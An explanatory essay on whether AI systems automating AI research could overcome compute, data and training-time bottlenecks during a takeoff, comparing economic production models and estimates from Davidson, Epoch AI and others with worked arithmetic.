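# Would automated AI research remove its own bottlenecks during an AI takeoff?

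## What AI research uses up, and when one input holds back the rest

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In many accounts of a fast takeoff, AI systems come to do the work of the people who build them, so each generation helps build the next and progress may become self-reinforcing. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called the outcome an intelligence explosion. But research also uses up chips, data and time, and a shortage of any of these could hold the loop back even if AI supplied unlimited talent.

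Suppose a leading AI laboratory gains a million AI researchers overnight, each as good as its best human staff, but no new chips. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, opens with nearly the same case. The new researchers could look for better training methods, search for bugs, write practice problems for the next model or help design better chips. Some of this would surely help, but how much depends on what the laboratory was already short of and whether more researchers can make up for it.

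OpenAI may have enough computing power to run a million AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. This gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. A million AI researchers would use a twentieth of that capacity on the central estimate and half of it on the lowest. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system needs no more computing power than today's systems do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the first expert-level systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought,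 in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### The inputs

Making a new model takes six things.

- Cognitive labour is the thinking work of research, whether people or AI systems do it: proposing a change to a training method, writing the code, choosing which trial to run and interpreting the result.
- Experiment compute is the computing power for trial runs that test such ideas, usually on models smaller than the one the laboratory means to release.
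- Inference compute is the computing power for running models that already exist. It sets how many AI researchers can work at once, and how fast.
- Training compute goes into the final run that produces the new model.
- Data is what the model learns from: internet text, worked examples by experts and, increasingly, tasks on which a program can check the model's own attempts.
- Elapsed time is the calendar time a step takes however many hands are free. A large training run can last three months or more, which limits how quickly one system can give way to its successor.

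Experiments, inference and training all use the same stock of chips, so running the million automated researchers leaves less computing power for the experiments they propose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with nearly all the rest going to experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither the starting share nor the current one is public, so inference could still be a small part of the total.

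### Complements and substitutes

A bakery with two bakers and a half-empty oven can make more bread by hiring a third. Once the oven is full all day, a tenth baker adds almost nothing. The oven is now the binding input, or bottleneck, because it limits output. Economists measure the effect of adding an input by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more bakers' hours yields 0.6% more bread, the elasticity is 0.6. Once the oven is full, the elasticity is close to zero.

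Bakers and ovens are complements, since each is of little use without the other. Two brands of flour are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this difference as the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. (Some papers use a parameter ρ instead, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means complements.) When inputs are complements, output has a ceiling that adding more of the plentiful input cannot raise.

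*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reaches opposite conclusions about whether cognitive labour can replace research compute, using two models of the same industry. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. The second model accounts for experiments that must grow along with the largest training runs, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, drops to about zero, which means that research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions. The answer therefore depends more on how large an experiment must be to be informative than on how capable the AI researchers are.

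Complementarity also means that what a laboratory would lose by cutting an input is a poor guide to what it would gain by multiplying it. A bakery that loses nine out of ten bakers makes far less bread, even if ten times as many bakers would have added almost none. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining today's human researchers ten times fewer or slower to see why a larger workforce could matter so much. Progress would probably slow dramatically, as they say, but that is weak evidence that adding researchers would speed it up much.

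### The research equation

Most of the formal work on this subject uses one equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s to study economic growth. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so that A doubles when half the compute suffices. By one simple measure which Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match the early language model GPT-2, A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The equation for its rate of change is

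dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ captures the loss from working in parallel, as researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace. The exponent β captures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort can buy. With a constant human staff, then, growth fades for any β above zero, and steady progress needs ever more researchers.

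Automation changes this by making R depend on A. If AI systems do all the research and better software lets the same chips run proportionally more of them, R grows at the same rate as A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Whether that growth rate rises, stays constant or falls depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Eth and Davidson illustrate these three cases with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run.

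| Returns to research effort | Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Fades |
| r equal to 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Holds steady |
| r above 1 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but the rows differ in whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In the last row, the calculation reaches infinity after eight months. No real process can do that, because r has to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

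This toy model is too simple for this question because its papers come from thinking alone, while real research combines several inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in a laboratory that spends efficiently, R grows at the average of the growth rates of human labour, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by each input's share of spending. If experiment compute takes half the budget and stays fixed, 10% more of everything else raises research effort by only about 5%. If the inputs are complements, the next 10% raises it by less, because the scarce input's share of spending rises as the others become plentiful.

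Cognitive labour can itself run short in two ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI thinking can replace human thinking in research. AI systems must learn to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold up the rest. They must also need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips will spread the same labour thinly over more tasks. The slower of these two improvements sets the pace. Even with experiments and training compute left out of the model, self-sustaining acceleration (progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or human labour) occurs in only 49% of simulations based on recent trends. Running efficiency is the slower improvement in 80%. These results could change considerably, since existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

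### Three feedback loops

The laboratory with no new chips would not stay that way indefinitely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI:

- In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is the training of a new model, about three months.
- In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and turn out a stock of chips, which takes many months.
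- In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build and run more chip factories. A new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is wholly digital and AI companies can learn from their own workflows, whereas chip production needs advanced robotics. A developer in a hurry would start with software and, as the gains ran out, move to the feedback loop with the next-shortest delay. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, rising to about 75% if chip technology is also automated and about 90% if chip production is too, assuming regulation or conflict does not intervene. These estimates are judgements informed by past returns to research, and the last two describe a slower process than the first. Cunningham and colleagues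 add a financial loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that buys chips and data.

### The September 2026 statement

Chan and colleagues give the fullest recent account of the mechanism and the doubts about it. Their paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software and describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They conclude that this could radically accelerate progress, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Eth and Davidson are also among the authors, so the paper's agreement with their earlier work is not independent confirmation of it.

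Of the four sources of friction identified, diminishing returns has the best evidence. Ho and Whitfill used past progress in three areas of AI research to derive central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, though in two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and calculate that, if there were no other friction, full automation would speed progress up tenfold in about a year and a half.

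That number deserves some caution. A λ above 1 means that adding researchers speeds up progress more than proportionally, the opposite of the duplication that the exponent is supposed to capture. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how fast. If both were halved, r would stay the same, but the same method would give about 32 months for the tenfold speed-up instead of 17. The paper also acknowledges a deeper problem, which is that the historical data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the apparent return on research effort may have come from better or more plentiful chips. That would make the estimates too high, while the gains they miss, such as improvements made to a model after its main training, would make them too low.

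They find mixed evidence on compute, the second friction, and leave open how large the necessary experiments must be. The third friction is tasks that resist automation. These need not prevent an explosion if automation moves quickly enough, but nobody has data on which tasks they will be. The fourth is slow processes such as training runs, on which they report no direct evidence. They discuss data alongside compute. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and letting models learn from checked attempts works better in mathematics and coding than in fields like biology, where feedback from the physical world is slow.

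The loop may not sustain itself yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the gain since early 2025 at 9% per point, based on Anthropic staff's own reports of a fourfold productivity gain, which are probably too high. But the 9% is an average, and the effect very likely grew over that period, so the current figure could be closer to 15%.

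There are three views on what would happen if a laboratory gained a million new researchers. The first is that they would work on whatever was scarcest, making experiments cheaper, producing data and improving chips, so no bottleneck would last. The second is that some inputs, above all computing power for experiments, cannot be replaced or improved fast enough, so progress would level off however many researchers joined. The third is that the researchers would relieve one shortage after another, but each time another shortage would hold them back, so progress would come in spurts instead of accelerating steadily.

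## The case that automated research would relieve each bottleneck in turn

The argument that no bottleneck would last is that automated researchers could treat each shortage as another research problem. If training runs took too long, for example, they would look for ways to shorten the runs or do without them. Eth and Davidson expect that a bottleneck in training time would give the whole field a strong incentive to find other ways to improve its systems, and that this incentive would grow as the shortage worsened.

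Tom Davidson gives the fullest defence of this view in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for the research organisation Forethought. The note has two well-known forerunners. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model covered chip research and spending on chips as well as software, and allowed for a period in which AI systems do only part of the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) made a similar case.

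Davidson responds to the argument that machine learning is an empirical science, so beyond some point extra researchers would add almost nothing without more compute for experiments. He calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, but he doubts the economic estimates that critics use to support it and gives three reasons why research might get around a shortage of compute.

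### More experiments from the same chips

Research needs computing power only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of researchers. Davidson thinks this undercuts the objection, which assumes that an essential input stays fixed. Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If better algorithms let people train a model of that size on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run such an experiment.

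A larger workforce could also learn more from each experiment. It could catch bugs before a run starts, choose between ideas more carefully, compare each result with everything already known and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear.

Davidson considers a sceptic's possible reply that experiments may be informative only if they are close to frontier scale, each using, say, 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory could then run only a hundred at a time, and more efficient algorithms would improve the model in each experiment without increasing that number.

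He has two answers. One is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from trials that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. OpenAI did something similar when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But OpenAI was predicting how a method it had already chosen would perform at a larger scale. Finding out from small trials which new methods will work at that scale is harder.

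Davidson also answers with historical evidence. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer experiments of near-frontier size. If such experiments were a bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, in which nothing can make up for a missing large experiment. It is weaker evidence against a milder form, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for part of the loss. The evidence also applies only when the size of an experiment is measured against the largest training runs. If a large experiment is instead defined as one that uses 1% of a laboratory's own compute, the number stays at a hundred by definition, so there is no decline to learn from.

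### Reorganising research around plentiful thinking

A bakery with ten times as many bakers but the same oven would gain little in the first month. Over a few years, it might switch from plain loaves to decorated cakes, which take hours of work for each half-hour in the oven. Oven space would still be scarce, but the extra bakers would no longer be idle.

Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, uses a mechanism of this kind to solve a puzzle about economic growth. Studies usually put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ, below 1. Yet standard theory implies that σ must equal 1 for growth to stay steady while computers and other equipment keep getting cheaper. (In this case, called Cobb-Douglas, output has no ceiling, and more labour always helps, though by less and less.) Jones suggests that σ can be below 1 in the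 short run and equal to 1 in the long run. Each production technique suits a particular mix of inputs, so a firm that changes the mix gains little at first. Over time, people discover techniques that suit the new mix.

In Jones's formal model, a technique can produce at most a units of output per worker and b units per unit of capital. Output is the smaller of aL and bK, where L is labour and K is capital, so a single technique allows no substitution between them. Research consists of drawing new techniques at random from Pareto distributions, in which very good draws are rare but have no upper limit. Jones proves that, as the number of techniques grows, the best available output for each mix of inputs approaches a production function with σ equal to 1. In one simulation with 300 techniques, 1% more capital per worker gave 0.336% more output, and the theory predicted about 0.33% for the settings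 he used.

Davidson applies this to AI research. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, a shortage of compute would hold them back at first, and the speed-up would be modest. Then they would find ways of doing research that make better use of so much thinking, and the hard limit on the speed-up would disappear. Such a change takes years or decades in the ordinary economy, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might manage it in days or weeks.

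How well the analogy holds depends on where the substitution in Jones's model comes from. With any given set of techniques, output cannot exceed K times the highest value of b found so far, even with unlimited labour. Only discovering a technique with a higher b raises that ceiling. In an AI laboratory, b would be the progress that researchers get from each unit of compute. The arguments about reorganisation and experiments therefore both depend on a long supply of methods that do more with the same chips. Jones guarantees that supply by assuming that b has no upper limit.

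The timing is also open to doubt. In Jones's main simulation, the number of techniques rises from 50 to nearly a million over 100 years, at a rate he sets in advance, and discovering them uses no capital. A laboratory might need scarce compute to test a new way of doing research. Researchers could plausibly reorganise their work within weeks if they can judge the changes mainly by thinking, as with a better way of choosing experiments. This is less plausible for changes they can judge only by training models.

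One detail of the simulation favours Davidson. As capital becomes plentiful, the techniques with the highest output per unit of capital go unused, because there is no need to economise on capital. AI companies whose stock of chips was growing fast may have neglected compute-saving methods in the same way. If so, once compute became scarce, the first gains could come quickly, from ideas nobody had bothered to develop.

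Statistical evidence supports Jones on the direction of the effect but not on its size. The economist Robert Chirinko filtered short-run fluctuations out of the data, and his preferred estimate of σ was 0.40. Including the fluctuations lowered the estimate by 40% to 70%, so substitution does seem to be easier in the long run. But 0.40 is far below 1. If it applied to research with equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour would raise output by only about 60%. However, the estimate describes labour and capital in the wider economy, which are a poor guide to a laboratory that can change its own methods.

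Davidson also describes a limiting case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt. With infinitely many AI systems, a laboratory could replace compute entirely with thinking, because the systems could simulate its experiments by reasoning through the arithmetic of a neural network. Davidson agrees that nobody could do this in practice. The thought experiment is also of limited help because AI systems themselves run on chips, and simulating an experiment this way would use far more computing power than running it.

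### Several routes to better AI

Davidson proposes that there are several routes to much more capable AI systems, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of them. The routes depend on compute to different degrees, and a laboratory would choose the one that makes the best use of its abundant researchers. Economists describe production from complementary inputs in the opposite way, comparing it to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

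Some of these routes rely on small or better-designed experiments, and others involve little training. Developers can improve a finished model with better prompts, a short round of extra training (fine-tuning), or scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. A laboratory might also set up a data flywheel, in which AI systems produce data that trains better systems, which then produce better data. Eth and Davidson suggest that the field could even abandon machine learning and have AI researchers design systems explicitly instead of training them.

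Eth and Davidson apply the same reasoning to training time. Suppose a training run lasts two months and algorithms then become 30 times more efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of three to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If each run took a third as long as the last, an endless series of runs would fit into three months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. They also point out that companies choose how long a run lasts. Companies now accept long runs because these require fewer chips, but finishing early would be worth much more if a model could be out of date within weeks.

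Having many routes is less reassuring if they tend to fail together or run out early. Most of the methods that need little compute improve how people use an existing model, and it is unclear how much they can add without a better model underneath. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, the returns to research effort, is between about 1 and 4, but they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. Progress fades when r is below 1. The value of r would be near the bottom of the lower range if research needs large experiments, and near the top if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains.

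A further reason they give for the reduction is that each past increase in computing power let researchers work at a new scale, where the easy discoveries had not yet been made. On a fixed stock of chips, no new scales would open up, so ideas might become harder to find at a faster rate than the historical record suggests.

Davidson thinks the substitution parameter ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which makes compute and labour mild complements, so bottlenecks still matter. He expects the difference between those two values to matter little at first, but a great deal once AI contributes at least 100,000 times as much cognitive labour as people do. This understates the early difference. If labour and compute have equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about 32 times when ρ is 0, but only about 10 times when it is −0.2.

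He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. So even this leading defender of the view thinks an explosion of that size probably would not happen.

### Why inventors would work on the scarce input

Davidson's arguments concern what a large research workforce could do. The theory of directed technical change addresses which inputs inventors have reason to make more productive. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu identifies two opposing forces. The price effect favours improving the scarce input, because it is expensive and using less of it saves more money. The market-size effect favours improving the abundant input, because the invention applies to more units. The elasticity of substitution between the inputs determines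 which force is stronger.

A short calculation shows how. Let K be the stock of experiment compute and X the number of useful experiments per unit of compute, so that XK is the number of experiments. Let L be cognitive labour and M the productivity of each unit of it. Inventions can raise either X or M. If the two inputs have equal weights, then

- the price of an experiment relative to a unit of effective labour is (XK/ML)^(−1/σ);
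- the size of the market for experiments relative to that for labour is XK/ML;
- the gain from raising X by 1%, relative to the gain from raising M by 1%, is the product of the two, (XK/ML)^((σ−1)/σ).

When σ is below 1, the last exponent is negative, so the scarcer experiments become, the greater the return to improving them. The price effect is stronger in this case because the scarce input becomes expensive faster than its market shrinks. When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger, and invention shifts toward whichever input is already plentiful. When σ is 1, scarcity does not affect the return.

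Critics say that compute and labour are complements, but this also supports the view that automated research would relieve its own bottlenecks. Inventors have the strongest reason to work on a scarce input when inputs are complements, because the reward for easing a bottleneck grows with its severity.

Growth economists have mostly studied the opposite case, the ordinary economy, in which machines accumulate faster than workers. In many of their models, technical change makes labour more productive in the long run. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derives that result from the same assumption about the distribution of ideas that makes σ equal to 1. In an automated laboratory, labour would accumulate faster than compute, so technical change would naturally make compute more productive. The theory assumes that inventors follow the rewards,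 and whether a real AI company would do so is a separate question.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from any published model. Let research effort be

R = [0.5(XK)^ρ + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with ρ = −0.4, so that σ is about 0.7. That is roughly an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing that researchers at Epoch AI have used to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Compute K stays at 1, and L = 1 stands for the laboratory's present research staff. With X also at 1, research effort starts at 1.

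| Cognitive labour (L) | Research effort when X = 1 | Research effort when X = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.85 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.60 | 55 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.63 | 56 |

At the start, labour and experiments are equally scarce, and a tenfold increase in either raises research effort to 2.45. Once labour has grown a millionfold, another tenfold increase in labour raises research effort only from 5.60 to 5.63, while running ten times more experiments on the same chips raises it to 55.

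The two forces in Acemoglu's theory explain the difference. With a million units of labour and one unit of experiments, an experiment is worth about 250 million times as much as a unit of labour, but there are a million times fewer experiments to improve. A 1% improvement in experiments is therefore worth about 250 times as much as a 1% improvement in labour.

As labour grows without limit, research effort approaches a ceiling of 5.66 times XK. Adding researchers only brings the laboratory closer to that ceiling, while increasing X raises it. A critic who computes the ceiling with X fixed at 1 assumes that none of the million researchers will make experiments more efficient. The example shows how much a tenfold rise in X would increase research effort, but it doesn't show how researchers would achieve that rise or whether it is possible.

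### When working on the bottleneck sustains acceleration

A one-time improvement in X raises the pace of research only once. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips, X has to keep rising as ideas get harder to find. The research equation, dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β), determines how fast X must rise, with a higher β meaning that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The derivation is again illustrative arithmetic.

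Suppose that gains in algorithmic efficiency turn into useful experiments according to X = A^s. If s is 1, doubling efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, as in Davidson's argument. If s is 0, it adds none, as in the sceptic's reply about near-frontier experiments. When compute binds, labour is so plentiful that research effort depends only on XK, and since K is constant, R is proportional to A^s. Substituting this into the research equation gives

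dA/dt ∝ A^(sλ) · A^(1−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(sλ−β). The growth rate rises with A only if sλ is greater than β. In other words, s must be greater than 1/r, because r is λ/β.

For example, s has to be above 0.72 if λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages that Chan and colleagues took from past research.

| Exponent s | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Growth rate after A has risen 32-fold, relative to the start |
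|---|---|---|
| 1 | +31% | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | +3% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | −19% | 0.34 |
| 0 | −50% | 0.03 |

So making experiments more efficient is not enough. If half of each efficiency gain, measured in doublings, turned into more useful experiments, AI researchers would continually relieve the bottleneck, but progress would still slow down. The threshold also depends on r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, imply thresholds from 0.83 down to 0.53. If growth in computing power inflated those estimates, the true threshold is higher, and if r is below 1, progress would not keep accelerating even if every efficiency gain turned fully into more experiments.

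Better experimental design could raise X beyond what efficiency alone provides. With fewer bugs and wasted runs, each unit of compute would yield more useful experiments. But these gains end when there are no more bugs or wasted runs to remove, so they are more likely to raise the pace of research for a while than to keep it rising.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a condition of the same form. They assume that σ equals 1 and that the number of experiments stays constant while cognitive labour grows in proportion to software quality. Progress then accelerates if αλ > β, where α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. The gain comes entirely from extra cognitive labour, whereas in the condition sλ > β it comes entirely from extra experiments.

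In both cases, progress accelerates when λ[w + s(1−w)] is greater than β, where w is the elasticity of research effort with respect to cognitive labour. When σ is 1, w is always α, so adding cognitive labour keeps raising research effort. With complements, w falls towards zero as labour outgrows experiments, and is about 0.4% in the worked example with a million units of labour. Acceleration then depends on whether λs is greater than β. If s is 1, experiments multiply as fast as researchers do and the value of w no longer matters. Scarce compute then lowers the pace of research without stopping it from accelerating.

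Davidson and Houlden estimate that their version of r, which already includes α, is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gives about a 60% chance that progress would speed up further after the initial boost from automation. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the median is close enough to 1 that a fairly small error could reverse the conclusion. The equivalent calculation for complements needs a measured value of s, which depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

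### What the formal models leave out

The most detailed economic models of the feedback loop do not yet include directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues leave it for future work, along with separate research sectors for software, hardware and data. Their models trace how compute, labour and data affect progress, but the laboratory in them does not respond to a shortage by choosing to make the scarce input more productive. The models therefore cannot yet be used to test the central claim of the first view.

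An appendix to the same paper shows why the omission matters. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues indicates that algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this pattern as C = min(A, T) · T, where capabilities C equal training compute T multiplied by either T or the level of algorithms A, whichever is smaller. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capabilities until compute increases. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips therefore couldn't get past T², however many ideas its AI researchers had.

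Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms useful only to a laboratory permanently short of compute. AI researchers told to improve themselves on fixed compute might instead find ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement may still be feasible on fixed compute, but only through some kind of directed technical change. Past rates of progress are a poor guide to how well that would work, since the leading laboratories have rarely had to try it.

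## The case that scarce compute caps the speed-up

No leading laboratory has tested how much progress it could make by adding researchers alone, so people who expect compute to limit research rely on evidence from industries where economists have measured how well labour and capital replace each other. Davidson set out to answer the version of this argument in Epoch AI's essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

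Epoch AI accepts that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research. But research also needs data from experiments, and experiments need compute. If effort and experiments are complements, acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Obtaining more chips then takes physical work. AI could speed up that work too, but only once it had spread through the semiconductor supply chain and probably through much of the economy.

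Two observations support the case that scarce compute would cap the speed-up. Of the kinds of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch AI acknowledges, it does not show how far researchers' work could replace them. Researchers have also been automating parts of their own work for decades, with software libraries and more recently with AI coding tools, and the benefits were modest. However, that is evidence about how well one research task replaces another, not how well thinking replaces experiments. It also predates the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026.

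Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for AI research. It used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that if the inputs to AI research are equally complementary, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It called the evidence low-quality and considered such an explosion unlikely but possible.

### Deriving the ceiling

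The argument depends on the production formula from the earlier worked example. With K for compute, L for cognitive labour and γ for the weight on compute, research effort is

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ is the same as 1/L^|ρ|, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains, and R approaches γ^(1/ρ) · K. If the two inputs have equal weights (γ = ½) and K stays at its present level of 1, the ceiling is

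R = 2^(1/|ρ|)

The table shows this ceiling, as a multiple of today's research effort, for several values of ρ. The last column is an illustrative calculation using the same formula.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on research effort | Labour needed to reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 14,000 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 100 | 2.5 million |
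| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,000 | 280 billion |
| 0 | 1 | None | – |

Small changes in ρ greatly affect how soon the ceiling matters. At −0.4, a laboratory with 17 times its present labour would be halfway to the ceiling, and most of a million new researchers would add little. At −0.15, it would need 2.5 million times its present labour to get halfway, so the ceiling would hardly matter in the early stages.

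The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. In a laboratory that spends efficiently, γ is compute's share of research spending today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training leading models went on researchers' salaries. If compute's weight is two-thirds rather than half, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2. The weight matters about as much here as the disagreement over ρ, though Davidson treats it as a minor detail.

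Under a ceiling on research effort, progress continues but slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find and effort can no longer grow to compensate. Davidson says he does not know where Epoch AI's "less than an order of magnitude" comes from, but the research equation gives a similar figure. Suppose a laboratory immediately reaches its ceiling of C times today's research effort. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, jumps to C^λ times today's and then declines in proportion to A^(−β). It returns to today's rate once efficiency has risen by a factor of C^(λ/β), or C^r. With a ceiling of 5.7 and r equal to 1, the speed-up is gone after a 5.7-fold improvement. With r at 1.2 the figure is 8, and with r at 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, it is about 27. Epoch AI's claim therefore follows from its value of σ if the returns to research are near the low end and each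 experiment keeps using as much compute as before.

### An estimate from American factories

The 0.7 figure comes from a working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014). Oberfield and Raval compared manufacturing plants in parts of the United States with different wages. Where labour costs more, plants use more machinery per worker, and the size of that difference gives the elasticity within a plant. Wages might be high somewhere because the local plants use unusual technology, which would distort the comparison. The published version (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) addresses this by using only wage differences that come from the supply of workers, such as those due to a pleasant climate.

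A whole industry can adjust more than any single plant. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on machinery have a cost advantage, and customers buy more from them. In the simplest version of the model, the elasticity for the sector is

σ(sector) = (1−χ) · σ(plant) + χ · ε

where ε measures how readily customers switch between products and χ measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. Oberfield and Raval estimate the plant-level elasticity at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Shifts between plants account for about a third of all substitution and bring the sector's elasticity to between 0.5 and 0.7, slightly lower than the working paper's estimate. The published range corresponds to ceilings between 2 and 5, so the revision makes Epoch AI's case a little stronger.

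It is unclear which of these estimates applies to a laboratory. A laboratory is a single firm, which would suggest the lower, plant-level range. But it runs many projects and can shift effort towards those that need little compute, much as customers move between factories, which would suggest a higher figure. Oberfield and Raval also find that the elasticity lies between their main estimate and 1 when they allow the available technology to change in response to prices. That is consistent with the argument that researchers can change their production technique, but it doesn't establish how close to 1 the elasticity gets.

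### Davidson's objections

In his note for Forethought, Davidson says that, as he understands it, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between about 2 and 100 times. He gives several reasons why those estimates are weak evidence about an automated laboratory.

Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Economists chose it largely for its convenient mathematical properties. With equal weights, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.41 when ρ is 0 and by 1.38 when ρ is −0.4, a difference that would be hard to detect. If labour grows a millionfold, research effort grows by a factor of 1,000 when ρ is 0 but only 5.6 when ρ is −0.4. These data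 also can't be used to confirm that ρ stays near zero over such a range.

The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher in a company were as good as its best one, instead of as good as the median. The median answer was six times faster. If they are right, better human researchers alone could exceed the ceiling of 5.7 that ρ = −0.4 allows for unlimited labour. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they conflict with that ceiling, so either the respondents overestimate talent or a formula that counts only the quantity of labour is wrong for research.

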